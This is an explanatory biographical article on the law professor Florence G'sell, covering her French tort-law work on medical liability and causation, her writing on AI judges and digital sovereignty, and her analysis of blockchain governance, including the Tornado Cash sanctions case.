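# Florence G'sell: career and work from French private law to AI governance

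## Education and academic posts

Florence G'sell is a French professor of private law who works on the regulation of digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). She is a visiting professor at Stanford University, where she directs the Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies. The program studies how governments can regulate new technologies such as generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request. Her home university is the University of Lorraine, in eastern France, and from 2019 to 2025 she also held a chair on digital governance at Sciences Po, the Paris university for the social sciences. She began her career in the law on compensation for harm. Some of her early work, including *Medical Malpractice and Compensation in France, Part I* (2011), appeared under the name G'sell-Macrez.

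### Training as a private lawyer

According to Stanford University's *Florence G'sell*, her most recent official biography, G'sell graduated from Sciences Po, is a member of the Paris Bar, and holds a doctorate in private law from the University of Paris I Panthéon-Sorbonne and the agrégation in private law and criminal sciences. She received the doctorate in 2005.

Private law governs relations between persons and companies, in matters such as contract, property, family and liability for harm. French lawyers distinguish it from public law, which covers the constitution and the administration, and the division matters because France has separate courts for each. Criminal law resembles public law in that a prosecution sets the state against a person, but the ordinary courts try crimes as well as civil disputes. EPFL, the Swiss technical university, accordingly groups criminal law with civil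 law in its outline of the French system. G'sell's qualification is called "private law and criminal sciences" for the same reason.

Within private law, G'sell specialized in tort law, the rules on when someone must compensate another for harm outside a contract. French lawyers call this field civil liability. A claimant traditionally has to show a harmful event, damage and a causal link between them, according to a thesis summary in Sudoc, the catalogue of French university libraries. G'sell wrote her doctoral thesis on the causal link, under the title *Recherches sur la notion de causalité* ("Research on the notion of causation"), according to a footnote in her later article, G'sell (2016), *Causation, Counterfactuals and Probabilities in Philosophy and Legal Thinking*.

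French judgments from the year of the thesis show why causation can be a difficult part of a claim. In *Responsabilité civile*, a survey of recent case law, Brun and Jourdain (2006) discussed the case of a man disabled by a road accident in 1974. His three children, all born after the accident, sued because they had never been able to play with their father in the normal way. An appeal court awarded them compensation, but in February 2005 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, overturned the award because it found no causal link between the accident and their loss. Yet the children would not have suffered this loss without the accident, and the court generally favours a theory that treats any necessary condition of a harm as a cause of it. Brun and Jourdain agreed with the result but would have justified it on the ground that the children had never known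 their father healthy, so their situation had not got worse.

The court gave two more judgments on the same day in October 2005. In both cases, the victim of a road accident needed blood transfusions and caught hepatitis C from them. In one, the court allowed the French blood service to claim a contribution from the driver who had caused the accident, because without the accident there would have been no transfusion. In the other, the victim was to blame for the accident, so the same reasoning would have counted against the victim's own claim. The court avoided the question of causation and held that the blood service could not use the victim's fault as a defence. Brun and Jourdain approved of both outcomes but admitted that they seem to contradict each other on causation.

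They opened this discussion by remarking that everything had already been said about causation, yet it remained an inexhaustible source of litigation, and they cited G'sell's thesis there under a slightly different title. One citation is weak evidence of influence, especially since Patrice Jourdain taught at Paris I, which had awarded the doctorate, but it does show that specialists knew the thesis within a year or so.

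The agrégation is a French national competitive examination and a main route to a law professorship. (Another examination with the same name recruits schoolteachers.) Candidates, who already have a doctorate, lecture before a jury that ranks them, and the successful ones choose among the vacant professorships in order of rank. The rank can stay on a CV for decades, as it has for Bourdelois (2025), an emeritus professor of private law at Le Havre, whose twelfth place led to an appointment in September 1993.

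### Lorraine and Chicago

G'sell was at the University of Lorraine by 2016, when an article she wrote on causation listed it as her affiliation. In 2018 she was a member of the Institut François Gény, a research institute at the university, and published a book on causation and shared liability with the economist Samuel Ferey, *Causalité, responsabilité et Contribution à la dette de réparation. Une Perspective interdisciplinaire* (Ferey and G'Sell, 2018).

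At some point before Stanford, she was also a visiting scholar at the University of Chicago, according to Singapore Management University's *Florence G'SELL*. Her 2011 and 2016 articles in the *Chicago-Kent Law Review* do not help date that visit, because the journal belongs to Chicago-Kent College of Law, which is part of the Illinois Institute of Technology, not the University of Chicago.

G'sell continued to work in tort law at Lorraine after she moved into digital subjects. *CV Mathilde Calcio Gaudino* (Calcio Gaudino, 2025) lists undergraduate tutorials in liability law there under G'sell's supervision, in a teaching post that ran from September 2020 to September 2022. By then G'sell had held the Sciences Po chair for a year or more.

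### The chair at Sciences Po

G'sell ran the Digital, Governance and Sovereignty Chair at Sciences Po from 2019 to 2025 while remaining a professor at Lorraine. She could do both because the chair is a programme of work on one theme, led by an academic. In English, "chair" usually means a permanent professorship. The Sciences Po chair holds events and publishes policy papers and calls for papers.

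The chair belonged to Sciences Po's School of Public Affairs, according to G'sell's introduction in the Souveraine Tech interview *La question de la souveraineté numérique renvoie directement au point de savoir* (2022). The school trains people for government, so it is an unusual setting for a tort lawyer but suits the chair's theme, digital sovereignty. Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state or the EU to set and enforce its own rules over digital technology and to avoid dependence on foreign suppliers. The interview's headline links it directly to the question of how to secure "our" technological independence.

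In 2021 the chair published a paper by G'sell on social networks as halfway between legal control and self-regulation. In November 2024 she announced on social media an article on the chair's website that compared the EU's AI Act with California's SB 1047. The AI Act is a 2024 law that sets duties for AI by level of risk. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed on September 29 of that year, was a bill on the most advanced AI models. G'sell wrote the article with Ashok Ayyar and Zeke Gillman, who had both worked on the generative AI report of her program at Stanford. For a time, she directed both that program and the Paris chair.

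She may not always have run the chair alone. ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, wrote in an author's note that she "co-holds" it, but did not name anyone else. The note describes a book from 2020 as recent, so it probably dates from the chair's first years. Every other biography names only her. She may have shared the chair early on, or the word may be a mistake.

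The end date is more certain, although some biographies contradict it. Stanford's newest biography gives her years in the chair as 2019 to 2025, and so does *Dr Florence G'sell*, published by the AI & Society Institute, the Paris research institute she has since joined. Singapore Management University's biography still lists her as holding the chair, though it includes an article from September 2025.

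### Stanford

G'sell came to Stanford's Cyber Policy Center as a visiting professor for the 2023–2024 academic year, according to *Florence G'Sell*, her entry in Stanford University's staff directory. Stanford Law School's *Florence G'sell*, a conference biography from 2024, lists her only as a visiting professor in the Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies. By September 2024 she was the program's director. The acknowledgements of Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024), the program's long report on generative AI, list her in that role and Ben Rosenthal as its manager.

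Those acknowledgements are also the best guide to how the program works. The report grew out of a policy practicum, a course in which students research a current policy problem. About thirty students took it in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Contributors then divided the subject, mostly by country. Jiaying Jiang, Jasmine Shao and Sabina Nong covered China, Arpit Gupta covered India, and Ryoko Matsumoto covered Japan. Ayyar and Chris Suhler followed federal and state policy in the United States, and Elliot Stewart tracked what the AI companies were doing. Computer scientists and people from the industry commented on drafts. The project was comparative law, the study of different legal systems side by side, done quickly by a team. G'sell had practised comparative law since early in her career, when her other main subjects were tort law and court systems.

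The money came from the Project Liberty Institute, a nonprofit founded by the American businessman Frank McCourt. The Cyber Policy Center thanks the institute for supporting the program as a whole and says this support made the report possible.

The Stanford centre that hosts G'sell's visiting professorship and the program has evidently changed its name from the Cyber Policy Center to the Tech Impact and Policy Center. An older biography, Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Florence G'sell*, uses the first name. A later faculty page, Stanford Law School's *Florence G'sell*, uses the second, though its title line still reads "Cyber Policy Center". The centre is part of the Freeman Spogli Institute, Stanford's institute for international affairs.

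Her formal rank also varies by page. The newest biography lists her as "Visiting Professor". The staff directory lists her as "Visiting Academic Staff Researcher" and places her in another unit of the Freeman Spogli Institute, the Center for International Security and Cooperation. The second title looks like an administrative category, and she does teach. In spring 2025 she taught *Governing Artificial Intelligence: Law, Policy, and Institutions*, which Stanford offered to both law and international policy students. Her spring 2026 course was *Is the Brussels Effect Real?*, which Stanford has scheduled again for spring 2027. The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of EU rules to become the standard elsewhere, because companies selling in Europe find it simpler to follow one set of rules everywhere.

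### Recent affiliations, and the post at Lorraine

G'sell has added two research affiliations to her Stanford post. One is with the AI and Society Institute at the École normale supérieure (ENS-PSL) in Paris. The institute calls her a fellow, and Stanford calls her a member. She joined around the time the Sciences Po chair ended or soon after, judging by the institute's biography, which refers to the chair in the past tense and lists as "forthcoming" a book on blockchain that Stanford dates to May 2026.

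She is also a research affiliate at Singapore Management University's Centre for Digital Law, which fits her recent turn towards Asia. In the introduction to its interview with her, *Regulating AI in a fragmented world* (2026), the French think tank Renaissance Numérique reported that by the end of 2025 her research had taken her to the region and she had built ties with universities in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan.

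Sources differ on whether G'sell is still a professor at Lorraine. Stanford, the AI and Society Institute and Singapore Management University all describe her as a professor there who is "currently on leave". Renaissance Numérique's introduction, from June 2026, called her "formerly" a professor at Lorraine and "currently on secondment" at Stanford. Those two descriptions are hard to reconcile. French university professors are civil servants, and a civil servant on secondment works for another employer while keeping promotion and pension rights in the original corps. Someone who had resigned would have no post to be seconded from. The English text is a translation, so "formerly" may just be a loose rendering of the French. Stanford's biography, which lists the book from May 2026, is about as recent and describes her as on leave. Most likely she has stopped teaching at Lorraine for now and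 kept her professorship.

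## Early work on medical liability and causation

Two articles in the *Chicago-Kent Law Review* present some of G'sell's work on tort law in English. In the first, from 2011, G'Sell-Macrez, then a professor at the Université de Bretagne Occidentale, explained how French law compensates patients injured by medical care. The second, from 2016, is about what it means, in philosophy and in law, to say that one event caused another. The two subjects are connected in medical cases because often nobody can know how a patient would have fared with better care.

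### Fault and its exceptions

*French Medical Malpractice Compensation since the Act of March 4, 2002*, published in 2011, covers the law after that act, known as the Patients' Rights Law. According to the abstract, patients had wanted better compensation, equal treatment and faster payment. The act gave public hospitals and private practitioners the same liability rules but did not merge the courts, so a patient injured in a public hospital still sues in an administrative court, and a patient injured in a private clinic sues in a civil one.

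The basic rule is liability for fault, so a patient has to show that the doctor was negligent, and a bad result does not prove negligence. Courts judge the doctor by the medical knowledge available at the time of treatment, not at the time of the trial. A wrong diagnosis is not a fault in itself, but persisting in one despite contrary signs is, and so is skipping an examination that would have corrected it. In 2009 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, ruled against a hospital because it had removed a kidney without carrying out the checks needed to confirm a suspected tumour, which did not exist. G'Sell-Macrez thought it fairly easy to prove negligence in French courts, where even simple clumsiness can count.

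Under strict liability, by contrast, a patient who catches an infection in a hospital or clinic need not prove fault. The patient must still show that the infection came from the institution, which is then liable unless it proves an "external cause", according to French Business Law's *Article L1142-1*, a copy of the main provision in the public health code. Doctors who practise outside such institutions are liable for infections only if they were at fault, a difference set out by the Conseil constitutionnel (2016), France's constitutional court. The state pays for the worst infections, which G'Sell-Macrez defined as those causing death or a permanent disability above 24 percent. The threshold in the code is 25 percent, according to French Business Law's *Article L1142-1-1*.

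Defective health products are the other main exception, though a less secure one. The code exempts them from the fault rule but does not say which rule applies instead. G'Sell-Macrez read it as making doctors strictly liable for the products they supply, but she doubted that this could survive alongside the EU's 1985 directive on product liability, which makes the manufacturer liable, and the supplier only if the manufacturer cannot be identified. In any case, the product must be defective, and she cited a 2007 judgment that cleared a doctor whose gloves had caused an allergic reaction. Later in the article, she cited the same judgment as an example of full compensation for an unusually sensitive patient, which is hard to reconcile with the doctor having been cleared.

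Before 2002, patients seriously harmed by medical care usually got no compensation if nobody was at fault and no product had failed. The Conseil d'État had made an exception for public hospitals in *Bianchi* (1993), but only for extremely serious injuries from a known and exceptional risk. The 2002 law created a national fund for such patients, the Office national d'indemnisation des accidents médicaux (ONIAM). It pays if the injury is abnormal given the patient's earlier health and is serious enough, which normally means a permanent disability of at least 24 percent or six months of incapacity. French lawyers call this "national solidarity" and distinguish it from liability, because the community pays for harm that was bad luck.

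### One patient's claim

Suppose a surgeon in a private clinic damages a nerve during an operation and leaves a woman with a permanent disability of 30 percent. She can go straight to court, or she can apply free of charge to one of the regional commissions that the 2002 law set up as an alternative. G'Sell-Macrez calls these commissions CRCIs, but they are now called CCIs because a decree of March 2012 dropped the word "regional" (Collectif Interassociatif Sur la Santé, *Guide du représentant des usagers en commission de conciliation*, 2019). A magistrate chairs each commission, and its members represent patients, health professionals, hospitals, insurers and the fund.

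According to Service-Public's official guide, *Refer to the Commission (CCI) in case of medical accident, nosocomial infection* (2022), the woman has ten years to apply from the date her condition stabilized. Because her disability is above 24 percent, the commission can open its settlement procedure. With a lesser injury, it could only try to conciliate. The commission's president appoints a medical expert, who can take comments from both sides, and the parties receive the expert's report at least ten days before the hearing. The commission must give its opinion within six months of receiving the complete file.

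If the commission finds the surgeon at fault, the surgeon's insurer has four months to make an offer. Once the woman accepts, the insurer has a month to pay, and it owes interest at twice the statutory rate if it is late. If the commission finds no fault but an abnormal injury, the fund makes the offer instead, within the same time limits. If the commission finds neither, it rejects the claim, but she can still sue. If she accepts an offer, she can no longer go to court unless her condition later gets worse.

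Insurers do not have to follow the commission's opinion. If the surgeon's insurer refuses to make an offer or stays silent, the fund pays in its place and can then try to recover the money. In 2004–05, insurers declined to follow favourable opinions in nearly 30 percent of cases, against about 1 percent for the fund, according to figures quoted in a bill before the Assemblée nationale. G'Sell-Macrez wrote that a patient could also turn to the fund after rejecting an insurer's offer, but according to Service-Public, a patient who contests an offer has to go to court.

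The commissions have not kept to the six-month deadline. ONIAM reported that they took a little over ten months to process a claim in 2025, and the expert's work alone took nearly six. An official report published by Vie publique found that delays had got worse even though fewer people were claiming for medical accidents. In 2025, 55 percent of opinions on admissible files favoured compensation. The fund paid about 1,065 people an average of €159,000, and victims accepted 96 percent of its offers.

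In 2011 G'Sell-Macrez was lukewarm about the results. About 60 percent of claims ended in a settlement through the commissions, but litigation had not fallen, and the average cost of a claim had more than doubled between 2002 and 2007. Courts found against doctors in 66 percent of cases, while the commissions found fault in 33 percent. She was right not to make much of that gap since, as she notes in a footnote, patients go to court only when the misconduct is obvious. In the companion article on the fund, *Medical Malpractice and Compensation in France, Part II* (2011), Helleringer worried instead that victims get paid faster and on easier terms but may lose some of the procedural safeguards of an ordinary liability claim.

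### When the cause is uncertain

In the nerve case, the cause of the injury is known. Causation is harder to prove after a late diagnosis, because the patient might have died or stayed disabled anyway. French courts handle this with "loss of chance". If the delay cut a patient's chance of recovery from 60 percent to 20 percent, the court awards 40 percent of the damages for the full injury. The method goes back to a 1965 judgment about a child left disabled after a doctor's misdiagnosis, but until 2000 the Conseil d'État awarded either full damages or none in hospital cases.

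G'Sell-Macrez described loss of chance as a way for courts to make up for an uncertain causal link, citing her doctoral thesis, although officially the lost chance is a harm in its own right that the doctor certainly caused. The award covers only part of the damage, but since a March 2010 ruling the national fund has been able to cover the rest, which makes the reduced sum less harsh for the victim.

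Some people who developed multiple sclerosis after hepatitis B vaccination went to court. In 2003 the Cour de cassation refused to accept a causal link because science had not shown that the vaccine could cause the disease. In 2008 it allowed judges to infer one from "serious, precise and concurrent" presumptions, such as a short interval between the injection and the first symptoms and the absence of any other explanation. But when very many people receive a vaccine, some will fall ill soon afterwards by coincidence, and such evidence does not distinguish their cases from any the vaccine caused.

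### Three theories and two gunmen

In the 2016 article, which sets out the theory behind such disputes, G'sell argued that the main legal approaches to causation in many respects extend philosophical ones, and she sorted both into three families.

Counterfactual theories define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. In the best-known version, the philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973 to check this by imagining the possible world most like ours in which the supposed cause is missing. English and American lawyers use a similar "but-for" test, under which the defendant's act is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The equivalence of conditions, the theory that the Cour de cassation generally favours, works in roughly the same way.

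Covering-law theories start from general laws. David Hume held that we call one event a cause when events like it are regularly followed by events like the effect. John Stuart Mill added that the full cause is the set of conditions that together suffice for the effect. In 1985, the American law professor Richard Wright turned this into a legal test called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, an act is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually existed and were enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without the act.

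In probabilistic theories, a cause only has to raise the chance of its effect. In symbols, C is a cause of E if P(E | C) > P(E | not C). Smoking causes lung cancer in this sense, even though many smokers never get it.

To compare them, G'sell uses the example of a man whom two people shoot at the same moment, each with a fatal bullet. Under the but-for test, neither gunman caused his death, because he would have died from the other's shot anyway. Courts will not accept this result, though Lewis himself was unsure whether either shot is a cause in such cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*.

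One possible fix is to ask whether the man would have died in exactly the same way, with the same wounds, without the first shot. He would not have, so the first shot counts as a cause. But if every detail of a death matters, almost anything that affected the scene also counts as a cause.

The NESS test handles the case more cleanly. The first shot and the other conditions it needed, such as a living man in the line of fire, were enough to kill him without the second shot. Those other conditions alone would not have been enough, so the first gunman caused the death. The same reasoning shows that the second gunman also caused it. Wright regards it as an advantage that the test does not require anyone to imagine what would have happened if the facts had been different.

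The probabilistic test, which G'sell does not apply to the gunmen, gives a result that depends on what one assumes about the bullets. If the second bullet is certain to kill, the chance of death is 100 percent with or without the first, so the first shot again fails to count as a cause. If each bullet independently has a 90 percent chance of killing, the first raises the chance of death from 90 to 99 percent and does count. G'sell shows a worse problem with another example, in which a man whose disease gives him a 90 percent chance of death is killed by a car accident that gave him a 60 percent chance of death. In her telling, the actual cause lowered the probability of the result.

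The philosopher Richard Fumerton and the law professor Ken Kress objected that NESS is circular as a definition, because one must already know the causal laws to tell which sets of conditions are sufficient. G'sell reported the objection and noted that many commentators still find the test useful for deciding whether something contributed to a harm. That seems fair, since a judge in a case with two gunmen needs a workable test more than a definition. However, her account is sympathetic to Wright, and she thanks him for reviewing and commenting on the article.

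### What G'sell concluded, and a rival view

Her main claim, that legal theories extend philosophical ones, fits the distant origins of legal theories better than their recent history. Much of the law does draw on Hume and Mill. But lawyers used the but-for test before Lewis published his theory, and law influenced philosophy when the philosopher John Mackie developed his well-known 1965 account of causation partly in response to a book by two legal scholars, Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré.

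G'sell concluded that French courts have not adopted any single theory of causation. They took ideas from German writers and used them pragmatically. She also defended the equivalence of conditions against the common complaint that it makes too many things causes, for example when a careless driver is blamed for a surgeon's later mistake. She thought critics were probably confusing causation with the separate question of who should be legally responsible.

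She thought that probabilities are more useful for proving causation than for defining it, and the French litigation over diethylstilbestrol (DES) illustrates her point. Two companies had sold this drug, and victims could not tell whose product had harmed them. In 2009 the Cour de cassation shifted the burden of proof to the companies, so a victim could recover from either. The Paris court of appeal split the compensation equally between the companies in 2012, while a court in Nanterre divided it by market share in 2014. G'sell and Samuel Ferey had argued for using market shares in a comment on the Paris ruling. If one company had 80 percent of the market, an equal split would make the other pay half the compensation for a fifth of the sales. The French jurist N. Molfessis disagreed, and called market share a "supposed remedy" for uncertainty about the origin of a harm.

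A rival school doubts that "cause" in law describes a relation in the world. In the 1920s the American lawyer Henry Edgerton pointed to cases in which two fires joined and burned down a house. If careless people had started both fires, the courts treated each person as a cause. If one fire was natural, they held that the careless person had not caused the damage, although that person's fire had done the same thing. Edgerton concluded that judges were deciding who ought to pay and then calling the result causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts now almost always impose liability in the second case too, which weakens his evidence.

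Legal economists took up this scepticism. They want liability to fall on whoever could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost, so they accept an act as a cause if it made the harm more likely. G'sell objected that probabilities estimated in advance are useful for predicting what might happen, not for explaining what did. According to the encyclopedia, this type of objection misses the point if tort law exists to give people incentives, because incentives work in advance. Her objection is much stronger if tort law exists to make people repair the harm they have actually done.

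## Work on courts, state power online and blockchain

G'sell already studied court systems when she turned to digital law, so judges' use of software was an easy place for her to start. She edited two books for the French legal publisher Dalloz, *Le Big Data et le droit* ("Big data and the law") and *Justice numérique* ("Digital justice"). Stanford University dates them to 2021 and 2022, though other listings date the first to 2020.

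### What a machine may decide

G'sell made her main English-language argument about courts in *AI Judges* (2021), a chapter on the "robot judge". She began with Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who created the early chatbot Eliza. He argued in 1976 that people should not leave important decisions to machines, which lack compassion and wisdom. She contrasted this with the view that courts might be wrong to refuse tools that can help them and that keep getting better. G'sell set the robot judge aside as highly unlikely and asked how far machines can help human judges.

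Some courts already use software to assess risk, such as how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Such tools are widespread in the United States but heavily regulated in Europe, especially in France. Software trained on past judgments can also predict how a court will decide a case or recommend an outcome to the judge. G'sell considered it very unlikely that courts would let software decide cases alone.

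In practice, it may be hard to limit the software to recommendations. A judge with too many cases who nearly always accepts its suggestion has effectively handed over the decision. The software also learns from past judgments, which show how judges usually decide, not whether they were right. G'sell's objection to probabilistic accounts of causation applies here too, because a court has to give reasons for its decision, and a forecast of its own behaviour is not a reason.

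The publisher's summary of the final version, *AI Judges* (2022), predicts that data analysis will let people evaluate the courts' work as never before, and that disputes will become quicker and cheaper to resolve. Humans would still have a role, with a "progressive and subtle redistribution of tasks" between them and machines.

G'sell wrote the chapter before ChatGPT, and programs can now produce text that reads much like a judgment. In *Not a Robot Judge*, an introduction to a newer Cambridge handbook on civil disputes, Giacalone (2026) still calls the image of the robot judge misleading and describes AI as changing how legal systems operate around people. That supports G'sell's forecast but does not answer Weizenbaum's moral objection, because a court that could automate its judgments would still have to decide whether it should.

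### Power over the internet

In her February 2022 interview with Souveraine Tech, G'sell explained how her idea of digital sovereignty had changed. As a lawyer, she had long taken the term to mean the state's power to enforce its laws online. Large international platforms weaken that power by avoiding some national laws and choosing the ones that suit them. She had written an article on these legal aspects in 2020, but gradually concluded that law was not enough. A country that has to buy advanced technology from American or Chinese companies will struggle to make them respect its values, so it also needs an industrial strategy. She accepted that this made sovereignty a matter for economists, engineers, entrepreneurs and politicians as much as for lawyers.

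G'sell did not want the word "sovereignty" to lose its political meaning, however. Under the French constitution, sovereignty belongs to the people, who exercise it through their representatives and by referendum. A state can be independent of foreign suppliers and still use technology against its own citizens, and G'sell found China's use of digital surveillance very worrying. She was also unenthusiastic about Estonia's system, in which government departments share citizens' data widely. The system reminded her of SAFARI, a French project of the early 1970s to link administrative files, which preceded France's data protection law of 1978.

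G'sell called the EU's new digital laws necessary but thought it a mistake to expect them to solve everything. In 2023 she published a general assessment of one of them, the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms deal with illegal content. She hoped users would get more say in running the platforms. When Facebook and Twitter suspended Donald Trump's accounts while he was still president, many Europeans were shocked that private companies could do this. G'sell noted that Europeans generally prefer to leave such decisions to independent bodies such as courts.

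In *Digital Authoritarianism*, G'sell (2025) identified three pillars of digital authoritarianism, using China and Russia as examples. These are control of information, mass surveillance, and a fragmented internet that isolates a country's users. She argued that democratic governments and the dominant technology companies can adopt authoritarian tactics too. She also suggested that the technology itself may foster a form of authoritarianism, because code is so powerful online.

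This stretches the term far. A platform can ban users but not jail them, and citizens of a democracy can challenge surveillance in court or vote against the government that ordered it. Her argument works better as a claim about methods. A company that tracks its users and removes their posts without explanation uses techniques from the first two pillars, whatever its motives. The third pillar fits companies less well, because usually only a state can cut a country off from the global internet.

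### Blockchain, from 2022 to 2026

If power online belongs to whoever controls the code, one response is to build systems whose code nobody controls, which was the hope behind blockchain. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers hold in identical copies. Each block of entries carries a digital fingerprint of the previous block, so the network can detect and reject changes to old entries. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that runs automatically when certain conditions are met, as a vending machine releases a snack after payment.

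In 2019, G'sell contributed a chapter on blockchain and AI to a French book on AI law. She wrote her first long report on blockchain for the Council of Europe, a human rights organization, with Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa. In *The Impact of Blockchains* (2022), they asked whether the technology threatens or protects fundamental rights. They saw uses for it in providing refugees with identity documents, distributing aid, protecting land titles and organizing votes, and they called it "an invaluable resource". They left out crime and the law on crypto-assets, which probably made their assessment more favorable.

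G'sell and Martin-Bariteau acknowledged blockchain's technical limits. Users appear under an address instead of a name, but anyone can follow an address's transactions and may work out who owns it. If a smart contract contains an error, it will repeat the error, and correcting it may be impossible. A contract that compensates travellers for late flights needs an outside data feed, known as an oracle, and its users have to trust whoever runs the feed, although the technology was meant to remove the need for such trust. Anyone who gained control of 51 percent of a network could exclude or modify transactions. They thought this risk minimal for large, established networks because an attack would cost so much.

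In 2022 they treated concentrated power mainly as a security problem. By 2026 it was central to G'sell's argument. *Balancing Code and Law*, her report for the Stanford program, argues that blockchain systems often distribute the technology but not the governance. Thousands of computers may hold the record, but a few core developers, large token holders, infrastructure companies and validators, who approve transactions, make most of the important decisions. Voting power often depends on how many tokens a person owns. Developers and the foundations that support a network also have a lot of influence but are not formally accountable to anyone.

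The change shows in her account of decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose members vote with tokens and whose rules run as smart contracts. In 2022 G'sell and Martin-Bariteau described a DAO as "fully managed and operated by computer code". In 2026 G'sell emphasized the people around the code, using an example from 2016. An attacker had exploited a flaw in the first DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, and drained a large part of its money. The code allowed the withdrawal, but most of the Ethereum community moved to a new version of the ledger that reversed it.

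G'sell thinks that concentrated governance, which lets the law reach the people in charge, makes regulation easier only up to a point. Governments have tried monitoring and issuing guidance, bringing individual cases, writing dedicated laws, and, in China, banning decentralized cryptocurrency activity. In her view, all four approaches face the same difficulty because the law relies on an identifiable intermediary in a particular place. Regulators therefore resort to regulating what the Stanford Cyber Policy Center calls "chokepoints", such as cryptocurrency exchanges, and leave the underlying protocols in legal uncertainty.

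The EU's main law on crypto-assets, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, does not cover services that are fully decentralized and have no intermediary. The EU's Data Act went further by requiring a "kill switch" in smart contracts for data sharing, but a contract that someone can switch off is not really immutable. The European Commission has since proposed repealing key provisions of the act.

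Courts have also treated some DAOs as ordinary partnerships. Each holder of voting tokens could then have to pay all of the organization's debts, much as either manufacturer in the French DES cases could have to compensate a victim. Decentralization may therefore increase the number of people who are liable.

G'sell calls the result a "contested zone", where code, law and the norms of blockchain communities interact in ways that no existing framework was designed to handle. The description is fair, but a judge could not use it to decide who should win. Her recommendations are also quite general: find sound ways to govern decentralized systems, clarify the legal status of code, and make someone accountable.

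### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hides where cryptocurrency came from, is a good test of these claims. Suppose a woman wants to move 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, without leaving a public trail. As Willett (2024) explained in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, she sends it to a "pool" contract and receives a password, which she later uses to withdraw 100 ether to a different wallet. The connection between the deposit and the withdrawal is obvious if she is the only user, but very hard to trace if thousands of people deposit and withdraw the same amount.

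The developers could originally change the pool contracts. In 2020 they gave up this power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, after which nobody could alter or remove the pools. They then announced a DAO, but its members can vote only on new projects and some optional features.

In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which banned Americans from using it. The Treasury alleged that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers known as the Lazarus Group. Because Tornado Cash was software, the University of Texas School of Law's *Blockchain Frontier* (2025) asks "who exactly was the U.S. government sanctioning?"

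Six users sued. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had donated to the Ukrainian war effort through Tornado Cash because he feared Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. The users lost in a Texas district court but won in November 2024 in the Fifth Circuit, a federal court of appeals.

The case depended on the meaning of "property". The 1977 sanctions statute allows the president to block property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. Judge Don Willett gave no special weight to the Treasury's reading, because the Supreme Court had ended that kind of deference earlier in the year. He held that property must be something a person can own, which includes being able to keep other people out. Nobody can keep anyone out of the pools, and even the sanctions had not stopped the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money.

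The Treasury's regulations defined property to include contracts and services, but Levin, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* that this definition did not justify the sanctions either. The court held that a contract requires an agreement between at least two parties, whereas someone who uses a pool deals only with code. It also held that a service requires human effort, and it considered the pools to be tools that people might use to provide a service.

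The argument about contracts is less convincing than it looks because it depends on the argument about property. A vending machine also sells snacks without a person present, yet its owner makes a contract with each buyer. The pools differ because they no longer have an owner.

The ruling was also narrow. According to Levin and colleagues, it did not settle whether the government can sanction smart contracts that someone can still change, or whether Tornado Cash counts as an "entity". Willett suggested that Congress might update the statute. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

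People still controlled some parts of Tornado Cash. Users pay a network fee to withdraw money, and paying it from a known wallet could reveal who they are, so many use "relayers", third parties who pay the fee and take a cut. A separate contract, which can be changed, keeps the register of relayers. It usually collects a further fee from them and passes it to token holders who have registered to vote. People were therefore making money from Tornado Cash, although none of them could stop the pools. This supports G'sell's view that there is usually somebody the courts can identify, but it also shows that identifying them may not be enough.

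G'sell sees the ruling as limited support for the idea that code can escape the law. She adds that the case confirmed that the law applies to the people who design and release such code. The Fifth Circuit did not decide that point, because no developer was on trial there. Better evidence comes from the criminal cases, in which American prosecutors charged two of the developers, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, with money laundering.

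A Dutch court convicted a third developer, Alexey Pertsev, who appealed. *Alexey Pertsev's Trial Featured at Dutch Blockchain Week*, a post by the industry advocacy group DeFi Education Fund, describes an event where his lawyer, Judith de Boer, discussed the conviction. By her account, the court reasoned that the code makes illegal funds harder to trace once criminals have deposited them. The code also makes lawful funds harder to trace, so much depends on what a developer knew and could have prevented.

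Other courts have treated developers more leniently. In a case about the trading platform Uniswap, an American court refused to hold developers liable for other people's misuse of smart contract code. In *Tulip Trading*, an English appeal court left open whether developers with real authority over a network owe duties to its users. G'sell is right that no coherent rule has emerged.

### The case for code as its own order

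Some scholars think blockchain has more independence from the law than G'sell allows. De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2024), in *Blockchain Technology and the Rule of Code*, distinguish rule *by* code from the rule *of* code. The company behind an ordinary platform rules by code, because it can change the settings to silence a user without being bound by the rules itself. They argue that a public blockchain applies the same code to everyone, so it resembles a legal order that exists alongside the state's. In an earlier article, they discussed such systems as "alegal", a term for systems that supposedly operate beyond the reach of the law.

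Tornado Cash is good evidence for them. Its website went down after the sanctions, but the pools kept working, and anyone could build a new website to reach them. A government that seizes someone's private keys can take that person's coins but still does not control the pools.

The claim that nobody is above the code is weaker, because the Ethereum community overrode the code in 2016. If G'sell is right that a few developers and token holders dominate most systems, those people are much closer to being above the code than everyone else. This objection does not apply to the pools, because their developers gave up control, but it does apply to the DAO and the register of relayers.

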